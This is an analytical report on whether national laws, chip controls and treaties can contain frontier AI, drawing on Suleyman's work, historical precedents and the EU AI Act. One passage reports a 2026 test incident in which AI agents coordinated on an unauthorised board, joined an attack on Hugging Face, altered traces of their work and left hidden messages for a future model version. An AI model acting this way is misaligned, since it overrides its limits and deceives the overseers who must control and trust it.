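# Can national regulation contain frontier AI? The containment problem across very different states

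## What it would mean to contain frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models. Customers use them to write software, analyse documents and answer questions, and increasingly let them carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Containment is a broader term. It is the central idea of *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman used it for the technical, social and legal means by which a society keeps a technology under control. He argued that containment requires regulation but that regulation alone will not achieve it. Governments have since passed AI laws, restricted chip sales and set up testing institutes, so the argument can now be checked against events.

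### Weights, compute and the five points of control

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) puts OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, at 117 million weights and estimates that GPT-4, released five years later, has more than a trillion.

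Whoever holds a model's weights can run it. Many leading companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to these "closed" models over the internet. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run such an open-weight model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers. Legislators use compute thresholds to bring a model under stricter rules once its training passes a set number of FLOPs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, defines one class of model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A regulator can estimate compute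 before a training run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability, because a developer with better methods gets a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

A state can act on AI at five points.

| Point of control | What exists there | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors, which a few firms make and large data centres house | Require a licence for exports; track large purchases |
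| Training | A run of weeks or months on thousands of chips | Demand notice above a compute threshold; require tests; forbid a run |
| Model weights | The finished file | Require protection against theft; restrict publication |
| The running service | The model as a company operates it for customers | Require approval before launch, monitoring and incident reports; order a shutdown |
| Use | What a hospital, an employer or a criminal does with the model | Ban practices; impose liability; prosecute |

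The number of people a state has to watch grows from the top of the table to the bottom. A few firms make advanced chips, while millions of people use models. Publishing a model's weights weakens two points of control, because nobody can guard a public file and users no longer need a company's service to run the model. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that even a government that limits access to the materials for building the most advanced models, such as chips, can do little about the spread of those models after training, since running one takes far fewer chips.

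### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman writes as an insider. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, worked at Google after it bought DeepMind in 2014 and later co-founded Inflection AI, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He now heads Microsoft AI.

Suleyman has defined containment in two ways. In the glossary of their book, Suleyman and Bhaskar call it the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". An excerpt that Rowe (2025) reproduces in *FROM THE PAGE* extends this ability to every stage of development and deployment. But in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an essay from the same book, Suleyman (2023) describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. These mechanisms are supposed to produce the ability defined in the glossary, but a state can have many of them, such as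 statutes, agencies and filing duties, and still be unable to stop anything. Suleyman also warns against picturing containment as a sealed box. He thinks a box may suit rogue malware or a pathogen, but he mostly means guardrails that are strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe.

The case that containment is impossible rests mainly on history. Inventors lose control of what they make. Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but the public wanted it for music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every basic technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. They call this tendency and its unforeseeable effects "the containment problem". They say four features make the newest technologies harder to contain: small actors can cause large effects, development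 is very fast, the uses are nearly unlimited, and the systems can act by themselves. States also pursue these technologies for advantage, and companies for profit.

The book argues that containment must be possible because the alternatives look intolerable. Uncontrolled spread could end in catastrophe, going without the technology could leave societies exposed to other disasters, and the surveillance needed to police it completely could produce a dystopia. These stakes are a strong reason to attempt containment, but they are not evidence that the attempt will work. The contradiction is visible in the book's chapter titles, "Containment Is Not Possible" and later "Containment Must Be Possible".

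Suleyman argues that regulators can only write rules for dangers they anticipate, and AI changes too fast for them to keep up. Rules also do not stop determined criminals or accidents, and they offer researchers and companies nothing to replace the rewards of continuing to develop AI. Above all, they leave the strategic motive in place, because every government that wants to restrain AI also wants to have it before its rivals do. He reads the European AI Act, then still a draft, as a sign of how hard it is to regulate something so widespread and fast-moving. He thinks Chinese policy combines a regulated civilian track with a military one that has no real limits. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling faith in deft regulation the "pessimism-averse answer", a way of shrugging off the problem. He adds that governments already face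 declining trust and entrenched inequality.

His own programme has ten steps. Carl Mitcham, Lukas Fuchs and the book itself describe them in much the same terms, the first two in a 2024 review, Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave*:

1. Fund technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit AI systems, so that outsiders can verify that safety measures work.
3. Use choke points, such as the supply of chips, to slow development and buy time.
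4. Bring critics into the work of building the technology.
5. Give companies purposes besides profit.
6. Have governments build technology themselves, set standards, hire experts and license the most capable systems.
7. Agree limits between countries, on the model of the nuclear treaties.
8. Spread a culture of caution among engineers, who would share their failures quickly.
9. Build public movements that demand containment.
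10. Make the other nine work together.

A national legislature can act directly on audits, choke points and the government's own abilities. It can also pay for research and ratify a treaty if other countries will sign one. It has little control over engineers' habits or popular movements, so even a perfect statute would cover only about half the list.

### Nine questions, with answers for 2026

Suleyman's essay ends with nine questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain. The first is about breadth of use. Technologies with many uses, such as computers, are harder to contain than those with a single purpose, such as nuclear weapons. Frontier models are designed to be general. Prabhakar and colleagues note that public agencies already use AI for translation, fraud detection and resource allocation. One general model can do several of these jobs, so banning it to thwart criminals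 would also take it away from the agencies.

He also asks whether a technology is moving from atoms to bits, because people can copy data faster than they can manufacture objects. Frontier AI runs on physical chips in data centres, but a model's weights are data that can be copied. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its release in 2023.

Matching an existing AI capability is getting cheaper, but being the first to reach a new one is expensive. Prabhakar and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of a query answered to the same standard fell by a factor of more than 280 between late 2022 and late 2024, halving about every three months. Meanwhile, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that the compute used for the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade.

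Governments could ban CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. The nearest alternative to frontier AI is a large industry of smaller, specialised systems. Keep The Future Human, a proposal for halting the race to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people generally), combines such "Tool AI" with legal caps on compute. These systems would serve a buyer who wants help with drug design or translation, but not the governments and companies that are driving frontier development because they want general-purpose AI.

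Three of the questions concern what the technology can do: whether it gives small actors large effects, acts autonomously, and favours attack or defence. An incident in July 2026 bears on all three. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, about 1,200 AI agents (models that act through software tools) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents tried to alter the traces of how they had completed their tasks. In an interview covered by Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, Suleyman said OpenAI later found that a model had modified its own working notes to leave messages for a future version of itself.

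The answer on autonomy is clearly unfavourable to containment. The evidence on asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because the agents ran inside one of the world's best-funded laboratories and a lone hacker could not have assembled them. It is still unclear whether attack or defence has the advantage. A model that finds a software flaw can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it, so the outcome depends on who gets access to the model first and how quickly the owner fixes the flaw.

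The difference in strategic advantage is clearer. Chemical weapons gave states little they wanted to keep, whereas AI promises both wealth and military power, and the two leading states are acting accordingly. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, and China launched its AI Plus initiative the following month. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Because the gap is so narrow, opponents in either capital can describe a pause as giving up the race.

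The last question, about constraints on resources, has the most hopeful answer. Frontier training needs large numbers of scarce chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. That is about 58 days on 2,000 chips running without a break. India's national computing portal, which serves the country's researchers and start-ups, had brought together a little over 38,000 AI chips by March 2026. Very few organisations can assemble such hardware unnoticed, so regulators have a short list of sites to inspect. But this advantage applies to the chips and the training run, and regulators lose most of it once someone has copied the model's weights.

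### Five principles and the single defection

Suleyman worked out the international side of his argument with Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group. They proposed five principles for governing AI. Governance should be precautionary, requiring developers to show that their systems are safe. It should be agile, because any fixed rule will quickly become outdated. It should be inclusive, by which they chiefly meant that technology companies should sign agreements alongside states, although states would keep the final veto. It should also be targeted, with different tools for different risks, and impermeable.

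Impermeability matters most for national regulation. Bremmer and Suleyman think the worst-governed country or company determines how safe everyone is from AI. In climate policy, by contrast, a tonne of carbon saved in Denmark counts whatever happens elsewhere. Their shorter IMF article, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), says a single defection could be enough for a dangerous model to escape. They want a regime that is easy to join and hard to leave, with oversight of the whole supply chain from chip production to the final user.

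Suppose, for illustration, that twenty developers in twenty countries each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of publishing it or losing it to thieves. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy gets out that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If one country reduces its own developer's risk to zero, the probability falls only to about 32 per cent. If only five developers hold such a model, each with the original 2 per cent risk, it is under 10 per cent. On these assumptions, a state gains far more from keeping the number of holders small than from perfecting its rules at home, which helps explain why chips are an attractive point of control.

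A national law can be useful even if it contains frontier AI only temporarily. The delay gives software owners time to repair flaws and lets regulators learn what a model does before criminals have it, so a rule that holds for eight months is worth more than one that holds for three. Taken literally, the principle implies that every national law is useless, and Bremmer and Suleyman come close to saying so when they write that regulating AI in some countries is of little use while others leave it alone. Their claim is too strong, and Suleyman himself lists buying time as the third of his ten steps.

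The paper proposes three international bodies based on its principles: a scientific panel like the one for climate change, an arrangement between the United States and China that draws on arms control, and a stability board with the authority to have dangerous open models taken down. None of these can begin work under one country's law alone.

### Who would do the containing?

Mitcham and Fuchs found the book informative but ultimately unsatisfying. They object to its central metaphor of technologies as waves, which implies that trying to restrict one is futile, and they expect professional historians of technology to find it simplistic. The objection is fair, because the metaphor makes it hard to see that companies decide whether to publish weights and governments decide whether to license chips. But the review offers no counter-examples, and we can learn how often restriction has worked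 only from the record of earlier technologies.

Their other, deeper objection is to Suleyman's constant talk of what "we" must do. The word refers at different times to Suleyman and his co-author, to AI researchers, to the West and to all humanity. He concedes that no functioning "we" exists and proposes to build one, but Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that anyone can. They borrow a contrast from the economist Richard R. Nelson between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Apollo had one goal and one agency in charge, while an international AI safety programme would have to reconcile parties who disagree about the goal. They also ask whether any nation or multilateral body could even detect dangerous AI development, let alone prevent it, and they suspect that Suleyman shares the optimism he warns against.

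National regulation is a partial answer. A state is a "we" that already exists, with courts, inspectors and the power to compel, and Mitcham and Fuchs concede that the steps concerning government and international agreement are among the less fanciful ones. But a state's authority ends at its border.

Suleyman's present job complicates his standing as a guide, because Microsoft AI builds advanced models and competes with the companies whose conduct he criticises. He has still kept up the argument. In December 2026 The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported his view that developers should not build what they cannot align, meaning make reliably follow human goals. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported him as saying that coordination between laboratories would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Microsoft has also written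 a code of conduct that, as TecnoAndroid describes it, includes independent checks and compute thresholds and requires communication between models to stay intelligible to people. The code is a company's rules for itself, so it does not change the point Suleyman and Bremmer made in 2023 that voluntary pledges are no substitute for binding law.

His use of the word has also shifted. In the 2026 interview, containment means limiting a system's autonomy, choosing which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment. This is narrower than the book's sense and closer to engineering. He now also worries that a model trained to think it may be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control, a claim CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* took from an essay on his website. He says this is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test. In GZERO Media's *Can we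 govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer said the real catastrophic threat was people using powerful tools for malicious or unintended ends. The difference matters to legislators because checks on customers' identities may stop a criminal but do nothing about an agent that leaves its test environment.

### Scoring containment on paper

The August 2026 framework by Prabhakar and colleagues is meant to make national AI policies comparable. It covers seven countries and the European Union, and treats each government's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance as a single portfolio, as it stood on a stated date. An evaluator scores each portfolio from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) on 25 criteria, grouped into five equally weighted categories. If the documents do not allow a judgement on a criterion, the evaluator marks it as not scorable instead of giving it a 1.

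Containment appears under the fourth criterion, in the narrow sense of isolating a harmful system. Its three parts are guidelines for research on containment techniques, restrictions on deploying systems that cannot be adequately contained, and emergency protocols for failures. A full score on deployment would require comprehensive restrictions on all such systems, which is close to Suleyman's position in December 2026. Several other criteria relate to containment in his wider sense, including emergency shutdown, institutional capacity, and cross-border cooperation.

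Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any country's full portfolio, on containment or overall. In their one worked example, on legal force, the European AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5 because they are binding, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would receive a 2 because it is guidance. By default, the containment criterion counts for one fifth of a category that itself counts for one fifth of the total, or 4 per cent. A country that moved from the lowest mark to the highest on all three parts of the criterion would raise its overall score by only 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise reading the category results before the total, and they stress that the marks describe what a government has written down, regardless of what its officials later enforce.

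### Questions for each national measure

To judge what a law or an export rule has contained in practice, six questions are more useful than a single score.

- What does the measure control? It may cover a type of chip, every model above a compute threshold, or a list of forbidden uses. Some measures control only what a company must write down.
- At which of the five points does it act, and can a developer or user avoid it by moving to another one?
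- Does it hold abroad? A developer state, which hosts the firms that train frontier models, can give orders to those firms directly. A dependent state gets its frontier AI from companies under another state's law and may have only its own market to bargain with.
- For how long does it hold? The usual measure here is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.
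- What does it cost, and who pays? The bill can include public money, lost trade, slower research and intrusions on privacy.
- What state capacity does it need? A government has to have staff who understand the models, money to keep them, courts that will back them and a legal right to see what companies know. Without these an inspector who arrives at a data centre depends on the company to explain what is running there.

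## Earlier attempts to contain a technology

*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) names refrigerator makers and the architects of the atomic bomb among the inventors who lost control of what they had made. Governments later restricted both technologies with some success. They also restricted encryption software, but most of those controls collapsed within a decade of the Cold War's end.

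### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number whose length is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to guess than a 40-bit one.

After the Second World War, nearly all the buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the United States classed all of it as munitions. According to Diffie and Landau (2005) in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a company that wanted to sell abroad needed a separate licence for each export and had to name the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often did not know who the customer was. For civilian goods with military uses, officials had to consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.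 The munitions law had no such test, so officials could refuse a licence even when the refusal would achieve nothing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had also wanted legal limits on research. When academics began to publish important work on cryptography in the 1970s, the agency hoped an expert committee would recommend restrictions, but the committee proposed only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily. Export licences were more effective. They also held back encryption inside the United States, because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a stronger version for the home market cost extra to produce and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

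In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Philip Zimmermann had already released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with far longer keys, in 1991. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before the case was dropped. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government did not dispute that the Constitution protected a book. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code online and won twice. The government relaxed its rules before a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

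American officials tried to trade longer encryption keys for guaranteed access. In 1993 they offered an 80-bit standard with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages, but few adopted it. Then they let companies export 56-bit products if the companies promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It allowed exports of 56-bit products generally and of stronger ones for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

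Foreign suppliers were ready to provide strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The paper quotes an official advisory committee on the German firm Brokat, which broke into internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers had. Brokat held half the European market, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The survey did not measure sales, though, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets.

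Allied support was weakening too. The United States had persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a successor to the Cold War system of joint export controls, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each member still applied the controls at its own discretion. Reports that an American-led intelligence network was intercepting commercial communications then convinced European governments that they needed strong encryption themselves.

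In 1999 a bill to loosen export controls on encryption passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration gave way before the full House could vote. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most of the world, usually after a technical review. Someone publishing free source code had only to send the government its web address or a copy. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and restrictions on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained. The bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) presents the power to review sales to governments and armies as a basic part of the policy.

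In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) count the controls on cryptography as a failure. Diffie and Landau, who disliked the controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The first verdict concerns knowledge of cryptography, which spread from the 1970s onwards, while the second concerns strong encryption in ordinary products, which stayed rare for much longer. The policy also did harm after it ended, because many servers continued to accept the old "export-grade" settings. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper, an attacker could force a connection down to those settings and, after a week of preparatory computing, break it in about a minute. The attack worked on 7 per cent of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular.

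The most important similarity between published AI weights and the encryption program PGP is that anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. But one programmer could write PGP, and it ran on a home computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and running the model takes expensive hardware. Governments therefore have opportunities to act before weights are published, and some afterwards, that they never had with encryption.

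Encryption is also a poor guide to the harm that follows when controls fail, because it mainly protects the people who use it. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Nobody can yet say the same with confidence about an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws.

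### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-flammable gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the 1970s chemists found that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

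The Montreal Protocol limits what each country produces and consumes, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. A government could therefore enforce the limits at a few chemical plants and at customs posts, without policing the owners of millions of refrigerators. At first, industrial countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the science grew more alarming and substitutes improved, they agreed in 1990 to stop by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

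The Montreal Protocol's fund, set up in 1990, pays the extra costs that developing countries face when their factories stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and donors have put more than $4 billion into it. The protocol also put pressure on countries to join by restricting trade with non-members. Members could not buy CFCs from them from 1990, or sell CFCs to them from 1993. Companies such as DuPont, a leading producer, expected to sell the replacements. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Some of the replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase those down as well.

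The Montreal Protocol's hardest test concerned CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. For years, countries had reported producing almost none. In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using the gas.

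A year later an international team combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how wind carries gases. The team traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase, roughly half the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It could not locate the sources of the rest because monitoring stations covered only part of the world. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the increase.

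The treaty's reporting system did not detect the violation, which independent measurements revealed after about six years. The damage was limited because the harm from CFCs depends on the quantity released. A few thousand illegal tonnes delay the ozone layer's recovery slightly, whereas one dangerous model on the internet can be copied without limit.

Frontier AI, like CFCs, comes from a small number of large producers, which helped make the protocol work. But it has no substitute that the leading states would accept, and CFCs never gave an army an advantage that its government feared losing. There is also no equivalent of the air measurements at Gosan. An outside observer can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but cannot tell from these whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

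### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises those five as nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the other members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five agree to pursue disarmament.

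Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promise by accounting for nuclear material. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and weapons typically use uranium with about 90 per cent. Raising the share takes an industrial plant, often with thousands of centrifuges. The other route, plutonium, takes a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. Inspectors measure stocks, seal containers and install cameras, then compare their results with what the state has declared.

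The system depends heavily on those declarations. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to several countries, including Libya. Even with this help, Libya never built a weapon, and it gave up its programme in 2003.

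Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a device in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before joining in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low. Weapons programmes were expensive, and the United States had promised to protect allies such as Japan and West Germany.

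Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make and necessary for the most powerful versions of a technology, which is one argument for chip controls. The comparison weakens with time because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas physics fixes how much uranium a bomb of a given design needs. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years, after six halvings, and a compute threshold set at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

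Each nuclear bomb uses up its own supply of uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI model needs thousands of chips for one training run, and its weights can then run in any number of places. Inspectors also have a harder job with AI. They can distinguish uranium enriched for an ordinary power reactor from weapons material, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

### GPS and the cost of relying on one state

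Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even European countries that had been American allies for decades wanted a system that the United States could not switch off.

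Users of a company's AI service, like users of GPS, depend on something that one state can cut off, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it restricted two American models. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of continued access are even less credible for AI, because private firms run the services and answer to shareholders and creditors. States may respond differently than they did to GPS, however, because a navigation satellite works for years while a frontier model soon falls behind. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China that is credibly on course for an independent frontier capability. A government that fears being cut off may therefore adopt another country's open-weight models. This would make it less dependent on one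 supplier but give it a reason to oppose limits on publishing weights.

### Why the precedents disagree

| Feature | Encryption | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few organisations can make it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the leading edge |
| People can copy the finished product at almost no cost | Yes | No | No | Yes, once someone has the weights |
| Outsiders can detect a violation from a distance | Rarely | Yes, where stations are close enough | Tests, yes; secret enrichment, with difficulty | Large data centres, yes; what they compute, no |
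| Most buyers would accept a substitute | No | Yes | Some, in the form of an ally's protection | For narrow tasks only |

Frontier AI matches none of the other columns, partly because a model changes as it moves from training to release. While a developer is training it on thousands of chips, the nuclear comparison is useful. If the developer then keeps the weights and sells access, the model is closer to GPS. Once the weights are public, it is closer to encryption. A government policy based on only one of these precedents would probably suit one stage but not the next.

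The cases are also weak evidence of how often containment works in general, because they are a few famous episodes rather than a random sample from the history of technology. Their timescales also differ from AI's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear test, and the deadline for developing countries to give up CFCs came 23 years after the Montreal Protocol. The best Chinese AI systems are only months behind the best American ones, so governments have far less time to negotiate before a second state has the same capability.

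## The European Union: a law with a dedicated regulator

The European Union (EU) passed its AI Act without waiting for a treaty. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for advanced models through its AI Office. Companies do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, but they must meet the duties set out in the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to punish companies that don't.

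### How the AI Act reaches a frontier model

The AI Act covers any general-purpose AI model, one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into other products. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* also gives a working test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

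The company that places such a model on the EU market, which the Act calls the provider, has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes a model carries this risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold as the technology develops.

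It may need both options. The chip time that DeepSeek reported for training V3 comes to about 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip did 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for that hardware, training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law calls for early notice because developers plan their compute long before a training run ends, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The provider may contest the systemic-risk label, but must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

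If the label stands, the provider must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and intrusion.

These duties apply at three of the five points of control: training, weights and the running service.

The Act does not specify how to test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that do not sign have the same duties but must show compliance in some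 other way. Meta refused to sign, but the European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

### The AI Office

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Press counts for the frontier team that summer were slightly lower, with the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, putting it at 37 officials.

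That unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed an official, Matthieu Delescluse, to lead it. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked in telecoms and technology funding, but had no direct experience in AI safety.

Recruitment is slow, and higher pay alone would not fix it. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says that Europe has few AI specialists. The Commission's fixed pay scales also make it hard to match the salaries that AI companies offer.

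The Commission's two main enforcement units had 71 people between them when enforcement began, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring them to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI rules, considers the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

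The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may matter more than a few extra inspectors, because a laboratory's employees know about failures that its documents leave out. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

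The office's technical means are less developed. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), the German trade site etailment's summary of a Heise report. Until these are ready, the office must rely heavily on providers and outside evaluators to learn what a model can do.

### What the Commission can order, and how large a fine can be

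The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a provider discuss how the provider assesses risks. If these are not enough, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. According to tportal, these stronger measures depend on a serious and substantiated suspicion of systemic risk.

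A provider that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access can be fined. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

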